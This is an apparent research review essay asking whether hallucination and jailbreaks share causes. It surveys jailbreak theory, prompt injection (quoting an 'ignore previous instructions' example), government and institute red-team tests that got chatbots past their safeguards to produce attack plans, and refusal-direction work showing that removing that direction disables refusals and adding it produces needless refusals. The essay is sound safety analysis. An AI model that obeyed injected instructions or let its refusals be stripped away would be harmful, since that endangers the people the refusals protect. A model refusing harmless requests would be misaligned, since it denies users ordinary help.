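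The theorem would not apply to a model that recovered reliably from writing harmful text. Suppose that after any stretch of such text, however long, a model had a 99% chance of returning to good behaviour and staying there. After one harmful sentence, it would have a one in a million chance of writing three more in a row, and the chance would keep falling as the run grew longer. No component with a fixed weight could then keep behaving badly. Qi and colleagues' training on replies that break off is a step towards such a model, but nobody has shown that training can make recovery that dependable against every prompt.

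Training might also help the attacker in one respect. Wolf and colleagues report preliminary signs that training on human preferences makes bad behaviour easier to distinguish from good, which would raise β. In the example, suppose further training cut α to one in a billion but made each sentence 100 times as likely under the ill-behaved component as under the well-behaved one. Six sentences would then raise the ill-behaved component's weight to 99.9%, compared with 50% in the less-trained model.

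### Why training leaves harmful answers in place

In its standard form, score-based training rewards good responses but also penalises a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, which keeps it fluent and useful. The ideal result of that compromise is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A harmful answer with a very low reward becomes very unlikely, but no finite reward turns a positive probability into zero. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, identify a drawback in this objective that comes from the difference between being helpful and being harmless. Staying close to earlier behaviour helps with ordinary requests, but for a harmful request the earlier behaviour may have been to answer it. This is the conflict of objectives from *Jailbroken* in mathematical form.

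Su and colleagues divide a prompt into a *concept*, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a *query*, the wording that asks for it. In their theory, the attacker may change the query but not the concept. People usually jailbreak models this way, varying how they ask for the same forbidden information. The theory assumes that the concept alone determines which replies are possible, while the query changes how likely each one is.

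Their first result, on pretraining, implies that a model that matches its training text well will also match the harmful part of it, unless that part is very small. For example, suppose a model's replies differ from the text by at most 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 5% of prompts concern harmful topics, the average difference on those prompts is at most 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If only 0.5% do, the limit is 2, which doesn't restrict the difference because the scale stops at 1.

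The second result covers models after safety training. Su and colleagues treat the probabilities a model gives to all its possible replies as a point in a space, then borrow a strategy from research on fooling image classifiers. If the safe region of that space is small enough, an attacker who can move the point a limited distance has a good chance of getting harmful output. Under their assumptions, a jailbreak has some minimum probability because training has not concentrated the model's replies tightly enough on safe ones.

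In Wolf's theory, the attacker can keep adding text until the weights shift, while in Su's, the attacker can only reword a fixed request. But both theories assume that safety training leaves harmful replies possible. Su and colleagues support this assumption with experiments by other researchers, who got harmful replies from safety-trained models just by changing how the software picks tokens. Neither result would apply to a model that could no longer give such replies.

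Training can still make models more resistant to jailbreaks, even if jailbreaks are "unpreventable". Su and colleagues modified the training objective to favour safe responses to harmful requests, and the resulting models did better than conventionally trained ones on two sets of jailbreak tests. They did no worse on a test of general usefulness, and the change did not increase the cost of training.

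### One channel for instructions and data

A language model receives commands and the data they act on in the same text, whereas ordinary software can keep them apart. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026) that this makes models hard to secure. They use *prompt injection* to mean wording a prompt so that a model does something it normally wouldn't, a definition that includes jailbreaks.

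Schneier and Raghavan give the example of a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. A worker would refuse because they have some idea of who is asking, what the job involves and what customers normally want. If the request seemed odd, the worker could stop and ask a manager. Schneier and Raghavan argue that a model reduces these layers of context to similarities between pieces of text, and tends to answer where a person would pause.

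People can be tricked too. The same essay describes a scammer who posed as a police officer on the phone and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. People also hear honest and deceptive requests through the same ears and have to judge which to trust, so a shared channel may be less of a handicap for a system with better judgement.

Separating the channels would also solve only part of the problem. It could help when a web page contains hidden instructions, because the model could treat everything on the page as data. It would do little about a user who asks directly for forbidden information, because that request arrives through the channel meant for instructions and the model still has to judge whether to grant it.

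Schneier on Security sorts the defects by what it would take to fix them. Overconfidence and eagerness to please are training choices, and the lack of a reflex to stop and reconsider is an engineering gap, but resistance to prompt injection needs fundamental advances in AI science. The essay calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" but later says nobody knows whether a model that takes commands and untrusted text through the same channel could be immune. The later statement is easier to defend, since the essay offers no proof of impossibility.

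Differences between products support the idea that choices matter. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) put the same request to four consumer chatbots. Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation from starting, and ChatGPT fell in between. Across the whole audit, which used long conversations, about one attack in three succeeded. All four products use language models, so the shared channel can't explain their differences, some of which may come from filters around the models, as Meta's early block suggests.

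### How well the safeguards held in 2026

The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about an explosive device and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. All four chatbots applied safeguards, such as refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques and obtained usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours. They used experts, research and surveillance to check that the plans were viable.

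The tests took place in spring 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the models tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Companies have since released stronger models. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO agreed with Anthropic that the results captured one moment, came from too few trials to be statistically significant and could not be used to rank the chatbots. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans.

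The tests show that determined people could get past the safeguards, but not how much the chatbots helped them. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new and says the advantage was speed, with work that would take weeks or months done in hours. It did not compare the results with those of people using ordinary internet searches. The output also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match a scheduled event.

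Refusals were common even in conversations where the model eventually gave way. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that one company told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third got harmless answers and another third were refused, while the model steered others towards something safer. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and found that three, or fewer than 1%, fell short of its policies, yet GAO still got information from ChatGPT that it judged useful for an attack.

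Kevin Walsh of GAO told an interviewer that current technology cannot determine the motive behind a question, which is close to Schneier and Raghavan's point about context. GAO had similarly said in December 2025 that AI systems cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones.

OpenAI then replayed the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra. The company says the new model generally refused more, offered safer alternatives, and refused the prompts behind the three responses that had fallen short. This is evidence of improvement only against old attacks, because the replay used a fixed list of prompts, while GAO's investigators had changed their approach when a chatbot refused.

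Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with experts who adapt their attacks. They look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. According to Computer Weekly, the institute's first review of trends, in December 2025, said it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

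The institute's later results include no model that withstood its attacks. In spring 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

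Attackers are also automating the search for jailbreaks. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a session in which a chatbot refused testers' requests for weapon instructions until they used a program to send it thousands of prompts. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to defeat by hand may offer less protection once a program can do the work.

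These models have not improved under the strict definition of worst-case error, because someone still found an input that made each of them fail. But such inputs now take more effort to find. That deters many people who would try for ten minutes but not for a day, though it protects less well against anyone who can reuse someone else's method.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is a different kind of defence, which the theories of Wolf and Su do not rule out. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the pretraining data of open-weight protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, though further training might restore what the filter had removed. Those models have a narrow purpose, and filtering is harder for a general chatbot because, as OpenAI told GAO, information that a model should withhold from someone with illicit intent may be appropriate in another context.

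## Do general arguments about language models predict both failures?

The explanations of hallucination and jailbreaks given so far have little in common. A model invents a birthday because it never learned the right one, and it gives a forbidden answer because its safety training didn't cover the request. Other arguments are based only on properties of every language model, such as writing one token at a time, or of every computer program. If those properties alone lead to failure, false and forbidden answers might share a very general cause. But such general arguments may show only that a failure can happen, and an operator also needs to know how often it will happen.

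### Errors that build up

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known argument of this kind. The trade publication PPC Land reports that at a New York University seminar in September 2025 he called models that write one token at a time "doomed". He said that developers could make them neither factual nor non-toxic, and that they were "not controllable". Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

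P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 5,000-token answer has a 0.7% chance. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

The formula applies to both failures because "correct" can mean either true or permitted. But each meaning needs its own value of *e*, and the argument doesn't connect the two. A model might make a factual error once in 1,000 tokens and write something forbidden once in a billion. The formula also leaves out the user's request. If *e* were 0.001 for forbidden content regardless of the request, almost every 5,000-token guide to growing tomatoes would break a safety rule.

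Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but lists three doubtful assumptions behind it: *e* is the same for every token, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error.

The risk clearly varies from token to token in jailbreaks, because Qi and colleagues found that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. For ordinary text, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, such as those that state a fact or a logical step. With *k* of these key tokens, they replace LeCun's formula with

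P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Concentrating errors in a few tokens doesn't by itself make a long answer more likely to be correct. Suppose 10% of tokens carry all the risk, and each of them goes wrong 1% of the time. The average error rate is still 0.001 per token, and a 5,000-token answer still has only a 0.7% chance of being correct. Arbuzov and colleagues predict a slower decline because they assume that the number of key tokens, *k*, grows more slowly than the length of the answer, *n*. But much of their evidence supports a stable share of key tokens, which would mean that *k* grows in proportion to *n*. They call their model a synthesis and acknowledge that no single benchmark has yet measured its quantities together.

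Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors are independent. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no outside knowledge, and the models didn't have to make a plan. Even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, it made more mistakes in later turns, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

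The same formula can also support optimism. Sinha and colleagues note that if a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of *s* is about ln(s)/ln(p). At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that number to 693, about ten times as many.

Recovery changes the result more than anything else. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of recovery. Suppose that at each token, a model that is on track goes off track with probability 0.001, and one that is off track recovers with probability 0.05. After 5,000 tokens, the model has a 98% chance of being on track, compared with 0.7% without recovery. Miranda suggests fitting both formulas to real systems that include an automatic checker, but reports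 no results.

Actual recovery rates are low in some systems. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks that required many steps and the use of software tools. The model later recovered from 18.74% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in 14.19% of the runs that had any. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 68 of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure became visible, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. A sample of only failed runs will understate recovery, and a language model did the annotation, but an agent clearly can have evidence of an error and still continue with it.

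Engineers can add recovery from outside. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked for each move separately and kept sampling answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a correct answer with probability *p* competes against one wrong answer, the correct one wins with probability

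1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The system completed it without an error.

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one and the errors differ from sample to sample. A model that has learned a wrong date will give it every time, and a jailbreak can also push every sample toward compliance. If an attacker's wording gives each sample a 60% chance of complying, requiring a four-vote lead raises the chance of compliance to about 84%. Correcting an output afterwards also does less for safety than for accuracy. A model can fix a wrong date in the next sentence, but a user who has been given dangerous instructions still has them after the model apologises.

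Compounding isn't a mathematical necessity even without these repairs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) considers a learner that imitates an expert by minimising log loss, the measure that language models minimise in pretraining. It chooses from a set of |Π| candidate models after seeing *N* example sequences. If the set includes the expert's own behaviour, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

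distance² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / N

where the distance compares the whole sequences that the learner and the expert produce. The length of a sequence doesn't appear in the bound, so a learner with enough examples can imitate long sequences closely. Whether the sequences are true or safe depends on what it imitated.

LeCun's formula predicts a rate only after someone has measured *e*, and in Sinha and colleagues' experiments *e* changed as the task went on. The formula gives no reason to expect that a model with a high rate of factual errors will also be easy to jailbreak.

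### Errors close to every input

Research on image classifiers offers a more precise link, between average-case and worst-case error. Classifiers mislabel some images that contain random noise, and they also mislabel adversarial examples, which are images someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that both kinds of error are signs of the same thing.

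They add Gaussian noise of scale σ to an image, which means shifting each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve of width σ. Treating each pixel value as a coordinate makes it possible to measure the straight-line distance between two images. If the classifier gets at least a share μ of the noisy versions wrong, and μ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy version to the nearest misclassified image is at most

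−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share μ of the area to its left. With σ = 0.1, the bound gives these distances:

| Share of noisy images misclassified | Median distance to the nearest error, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 |

Random noise moves a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values by about 5.5 and causes an error one time in 100. Yet a well-chosen further shift of 0.23 is enough to turn a typical noisy image into an error, and making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles that distance.

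A flat boundary between errors and correct answers shows why. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move an image across it, and that part has standard deviation σ regardless of how many pixels the image has. For 1% of noisy images to be errors, the boundary must lie 2.33σ from the centre of the noise distribution. The theorem behind the bound shows that no other shape of error region with the same μ puts the typical noisy image farther from the nearest error.

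The bound holds for any classifier, but it applies to noisy images, so it doesn't prove that the original photograph is near an error. In tests on two standard image collections, Ford and colleagues found that errors lay roughly as far from the original images as they would if the boundary were flat. Training models to resist adversarial examples usually reduced their errors on noisy images too. However, one model that recognised handwritten digits became better at resisting small deliberate changes but no better at handling noise.

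Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had already shown that random testing can badly mislead. They trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a deliberate search still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

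Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on this task, any model that misclassifies a fixed share of a sphere has errors near most points, and that these errors get nearer as dimensions are added. But a simpler network, suited to the task, learned a perfect boundary from 50 million points. When the researchers started that network at a perfect boundary and trained it further on one million points, its average loss on test data fell while its worst-case loss rose sharply. Training that improves average performance can therefore create weaknesses an attacker can exploit.

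Most theorems of this kind assume that data spreads fairly smoothly through the space of possible inputs. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption using the same images at different resolutions. Real classes of images occupied much smaller regions than the theorems assume, and the gap grew with resolution. Attacks still became easier at higher resolutions, but they conclude that geometry alone may not explain why. This doesn't affect Ford and colleagues' bound, which concerns noise that the experimenter adds, but it limits how far the argument extends to natural data.

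Text is a harder case because a user can't change a word by a fractional amount such as 0.23. One could instead measure distance by counting altered words. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that similar geometric effects occur in product spaces, which include strings of independently chosen symbols, but the words of a real sentence aren't independent. Ford and colleagues also assume that noise leaves the right label unchanged, whereas replacing "France" with "Chile" in a question about capitals changes the right answer. A jailbreaker also doesn't need to stay close to an ordinary request, so a limit on the distance to the nearest error may matter little.

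Even if a version of the theorem held for text, it would need separate error sets for inputs that produce falsehoods and inputs that produce forbidden answers. Errors in the first set would imply that an attacker could provoke falsehoods with small changes to the input, which is close to what Yao and colleagues did with altered questions. They would imply nothing about the second set, which might even be empty. The geometry connects accidental failures with provoked ones of the same type, and can quantify that connection, but it doesn't connect falsehoods with forbidden answers.

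### Proofs that failure is inevitable

The usual proof that hallucination is inevitable uses diagonalisation, a technique from the theory of computation. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, imagine lists of all possible language models and all possible questions. They count every answer to the first question as correct except the one the first model favours, every answer to the second question as correct except the one the second model favours, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version, in which a single set of correct answers makes every model fail on infinitely many questions.

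These proofs choose the correct answers based on what the models answer, and there is no reason to think that facts like birthdays or refund policies depend on models' answers in this way. Shi and colleagues add a more natural example. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, so a model has to guess or decline on infinitely many such questions. They count declining as a failure, so their result is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' example of a program that never hallucinates because it says "I don't know". They also prove that a model can escape these limits by consulting an outside source, but they make the generous assumption that the source always has the right answer.

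For safety, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's theorem that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved. The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that prints the text *x* is longer than *n* bits". Suppose an automatic checker could verify one of these statements. A program could then search through all texts and proofs until the checker accepted a proof, and print the text that proof was about. Storing the number *n* takes only about log₂(n) bits, so for a large *n* the whole program would be shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the verified statement. The checker therefore can't verify any such statement once *n* is large enough, although many of them are true.

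Vassilev takes *x* from the set of prompts that a safety policy forbids and concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. This doesn't follow, because the unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop all the harmful ones, although it could prove none of these statements. Vassilev also extends the theorem to truths in general, but that doesn't make one proof cover both problems, since a model can state a false refund policy whether or not there are truths it can't prove. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works. It also gives no estimate of how common such prompts are.

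Suzuki and colleagues accept that every model fails on infinitely many inputs but argue that this need not matter in practice, because the total probability of those inputs can be tiny. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but users ask those questions only about once in a million times. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough good training data, a suitable method can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes.

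Suzuki and colleagues' method memorises every question and answer in the training data and returns an empty reply to anything else. It needs an enormous amount of data, because even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. They offer the method only as a step in a proof. They conclude that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the training method rather than computability.

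This guarantee covers average-case error on questions drawn at random from the same source as the training data. It does not cover worst-case error, so it fails when an attacker chooses the questions.

The harm a failure can do depends on what the model outputs when it fails. If every answer in the memoriser's training data is permitted, an attacker can get only a permitted answer or an empty reply, so nobody can jailbreak it. It still fails on infinitely many questions under Suzuki and colleagues' definition, which can count an empty reply as a hallucination. The diagonal proofs therefore cannot show that jailbreaks are inevitable, because a system that is certain to fail in their sense can still be impossible to jailbreak.

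Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, objects that the diagonal proofs show only that failures must exist, and proposes a limit that depends on the task:

reliability ceiling = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the request, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the request removes. Suppose a parcel could arrive on any of eight equally likely days, which is three bits of uncertainty. If a customer's message narrows this to two days, it removes two of the three bits, so the ceiling is two-thirds. Training can't raise this ceiling, but it can rise if the model is allowed to look up the order.

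The same idea might apply to safety refusals, because a request often doesn't reveal the user's intent. If two people send identical messages and only one should get an answer, no model can treat both correctly. This limits performance but doesn't make jailbreaks inevitable, because a model could make all its mistakes by refusing legitimate users. Majumdar's ceiling also describes average performance on a fixed task, whereas an attacker can supply false context. Still, missing information could cause both wrong answers and wrong refusals, and an operator can sometimes provide it.

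### Three features of every language model

In a 2024 ACM Queue article, Mark Russinovich and three Microsoft colleagues come closest to deriving both problems from how language models work. They start with three features: a model stores an imperfect statistical summary of its training text, usually chooses tokens partly at random, and has learned to continue text as a person would, in a language with many ways to say the same thing. From these they derive hallucination, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document or email that it was supposed to treat as data.

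Their account of hallucination already connects ordinary and provoked errors. A model might recall a fact for 99% of the reasonable ways of asking about it and fail for the other 1%, which ordinary users would seldom use but an attacker could search for. Similarly, it might refuse 99% of the wordings of a forbidden request and comply with the rest. But the argument doesn't link the two percentages, so a model could answer a factual question correctly for 99% of its wordings and refuse only 60% of the wordings of a harmful request.

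Choosing tokens at random affects how often a particular prompt causes a failure, but both failures can exist without it. An operator can turn the randomness off, so that the software always picks the most likely token. The model will then repeat the same false birthday every time, and a jailbreak that works once will keep working.

Most of the detailed causes in the ACM Queue article apply to only one of the two problems. The causes it lists for hallucination are errors in the training text, facts that have changed since training, and specialised subjects that the model handles poorly. The causes it lists for jailbreaks are the difficulty of defining harm, which depends on context, and the model's susceptibility to the kinds of persuasion that work on people. Updating a model's facts would address several of the listed causes of hallucination but none of those for jailbreaks.

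The article quotes hallucination rates from about 2% for some models on short summaries to 50% in harder tasks and fields such as law and healthcare. These rates were measured and couldn't be derived from the three features. Because all language models share these features, they also can't explain why some chatbots resist jailbreaks better than others. Russinovich and colleagues use the features to argue that hallucination and jailbreaks are probably inherent in language models, and that operators should build several layers of protection and expect occasional failures. That advice doesn't depend on the two failures sharing a specific cause.

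One detailed cause appears in both lists. A model can commit itself early and then continue in the same direction. If it begins its answer to "Is the sky blue?" with "No", it may then invent a reason. If it begins to comply with a harmful request, it may finish before any safety behaviour takes effect. Qi and colleagues trained a model to break off harmful replies, and a similar experiment could test for this shared cause by checking whether that training also makes a model more likely to retract a false statement.

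## Does a model decline for ignorance and for harm by the same internal route?

An assistant should decline to give a fictional character's phone number because none exists, and the user's neighbour's number because it is private. If one internal mechanism produces both refusals, damage to it could cause hallucinations as well as jailbreaks. That would be a much more specific link than the ones in general arguments about language models, and researchers can look for it in a model's activations.

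### How to find a refusal direction

Most of this research follows Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just before each model began its reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

refusal direction = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

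Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 5) for harmful instructions and (3, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would be the difference between them, (0, 4). Adding it to a harmless instruction's activation of (2, 1) gives (2, 5), which resembles the activation of a harmful instruction. Removing the direction means setting the second number to zero for every instruction, so that later layers can't use it.

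Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. So adding the direction can produce a safety reason along with the refusal, even where that reason makes no sense.

A difference between averages also reflects anything else that separates the two sets of prompts, such as topic or style. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this problem for knowledge refusals in Qwen3-1.7B, where the raw difference partly reflected the questions' topics and how current they were. Researchers therefore need closely matched prompts to compare knowledge refusals with safety refusals.

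Researchers usually measure how similar two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine close to 0.

### Matched sets of four prompts

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and form. In one example, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number:

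| | Prompt to decline | Matched control to answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| **Safety** | A named neighbour in the user's building | The building's management office |

They computed a knowledge direction by subtracting the average activation on the knowledge controls from the average on the knowledge prompts, and computed a safety direction the same way. They did this for Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

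They also trained probes to distinguish prompts the model should decline from their controls, then tested each probe on the other type of refusal. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Highest cosine between the two directions | Accuracy of safety probe on knowledge prompts | Accuracy of knowledge probe on safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.794 | 0.847 | 0.589 |
| Llama, trained further | 0.745 | 0.854 | 0.631 |
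| Qwen | 0.789 | 0.805 | 0.580 |
| Qwen, trained further | 0.750 | 0.847 | 0.597 |
| Gemma | 0.711 | 0.859 | 0.586 |
| Gemma, trained further | 0.699 | 0.863 | 0.595 |

The two directions were most alike between a quarter and halfway through each model's layers. The cosines were similar in two newer models, at 0.78 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.72 in Gemma-3-12B. On a separate set of 125 matched examples, the cosine in Qwen3.5-9B was 0.76.

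Son and colleagues also report that the "common component" of each direction reaches 0.92–0.95, which sounds like stronger evidence than a cosine of 0.70–0.79. But it is the same measurement in another form. They define the common direction as the line halfway between the knowledge and safety directions, so each lies at half the original angle from it. If *c* is the cosine between the two directions, then

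common component = √((1 + c)/2)

remaining component = √((1 − c)/2)

| Cosine between the two directions | Common component | Remaining component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Even two directions at right angles have a common component of 0.71 by this definition. The reported figures of 0.92–0.95 for the common component and 0.32–0.39 for the remainder follow from the cosines, so they are not additional evidence.

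### How much of the similarity comes from the prompts?

Shared wording might make the two kinds of refusal look alike. Son and colleagues reasoned that, in that case, the two controls in each set should resemble each other at least as much as the two prompts the model should decline. The controls did so at every layer of all six models, yet Son and colleagues present this result as ruling out shared wording. Subtracting the controls is a better safeguard because it cancels most of the wording that a prompt shares with its control.

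Subtraction can't remove a difference that both pairs share. In the phone number example, both prompts the model should decline name an individual, and both controls name an institution. The instructions for writing the controls recommended public institutions for both types. Part of the shared direction may therefore separate individuals from institutions.

Son and colleagues matched the knowledge prompts to the safety prompts, so the knowledge prompts also concern sensitive subjects, including private records, forged documents and cybersecurity abuse. A model asked for a fictional person's phone number might decline partly because it would decline to give anyone's. A trivia question about an invented novel would be a cleaner test of whether a model declines because it doesn't know the answer.

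The probes worked much better in one order than in the other. The cosine between two directions can't show this asymmetry, because it is the same in either order. Son and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as evidence that safety refusals depend more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals depend more on a component of their own.

A difference in strength could produce the same pattern. Suppose all the prompts lie along one line, with controls around 0, safety refusals around 2 and knowledge refusals around 4. A probe trained on safety would have a cut-off near 1, which would also catch nearly all the knowledge refusals. A probe trained on knowledge would have a cut-off near 2 and miss about half the safety refusals. The accuracy figures are consistent with both this explanation and the one Son and colleagues prefer. The probes separated knowledge prompts from their controls with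 95–96% accuracy, against 82–86% for safety prompts, which would fit a larger shift for knowledge.

### Training one kind of refusal changes the other

To make the further-trained models, Son and colleagues used two existing methods. One teaches a model to decline questions it can't answer. The other teaches it to refuse unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones that only look unsafe. Training on knowledge first and safety second worked much better than the reverse, as these results for Llama show:

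| Training | General knowledge test, correct | Trivia questions, wrong | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 62.9% | 19.8% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6% | 8.3% | 74.8% |

They suggest that safety training suppresses responses broadly before knowledge training can make refusal more selective. Alternatively, the last stage of training may simply have the most influence. Knowledge training alone raised Llama's refusals of harmless prompts to 59.6%, while safety training alone cut them to 12.4%. Under both training orders, the probes transferred better from safety to knowledge than from knowledge to safety.

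The results of training on only one kind of refusal are more revealing, because they show an effect on behaviour without depending on the geometry. Safety training alone made all three models decline more trivia questions. For Llama, the share rose from 17% to 32%. Knowledge training alone made all three refuse more of a set of harmful requests, with Llama's rate rising from 21% to 31%. (That starting rate is oddly low, since the same model refused every unsafe prompt in another test.)

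This supports a shared route, but the extra refusals were not always useful. After safety training alone, Llama's wrong answers to trivia questions barely changed, from 19.8% to 19.2%, while its correct answers fell from 63.1% to 48.5%, so it was mostly declining questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Training one kind of refusal can therefore affect the other through a shared mechanism without making the model better at identifying questions it would answer incorrectly.

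### Steering a model towards refusal

Son and colleagues also added each direction to the activations of the further-trained models as they processed harmless, answerable prompts. Both directions generally increased refusals, most strongly in Llama and least in Gemma. Adding only the part specific to the knowledge direction led the models to cite missing information as the reason for refusing, while adding only the part specific to the safety direction led them to cite harm.

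They conclude that a model first commits to declining and then specifies why. The two directions differed most clearly in the last layers. In those layers, the common direction made words such as "sorry" more likely and words such as "sure" less likely. The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

Late layers are close to the choice of the next word, so a direction found there may reflect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. For example, nearly all the knowledge refusals in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* opened with the same phrase about a knowledge cutoff, and the late-layer probe was detecting that phrase before the model had written it. Son and colleagues found their highest cosine similarities in much earlier layers, so shared apologies are less likely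 to explain the whole overlap.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 types of refusal in three models. The types include refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, and requests that assume the model has a body. None is specifically about missing knowledge, so the study gives only indirect evidence about knowledge refusals. The cosine similarity between the directions for different types was typically 0.4–0.6, and the directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

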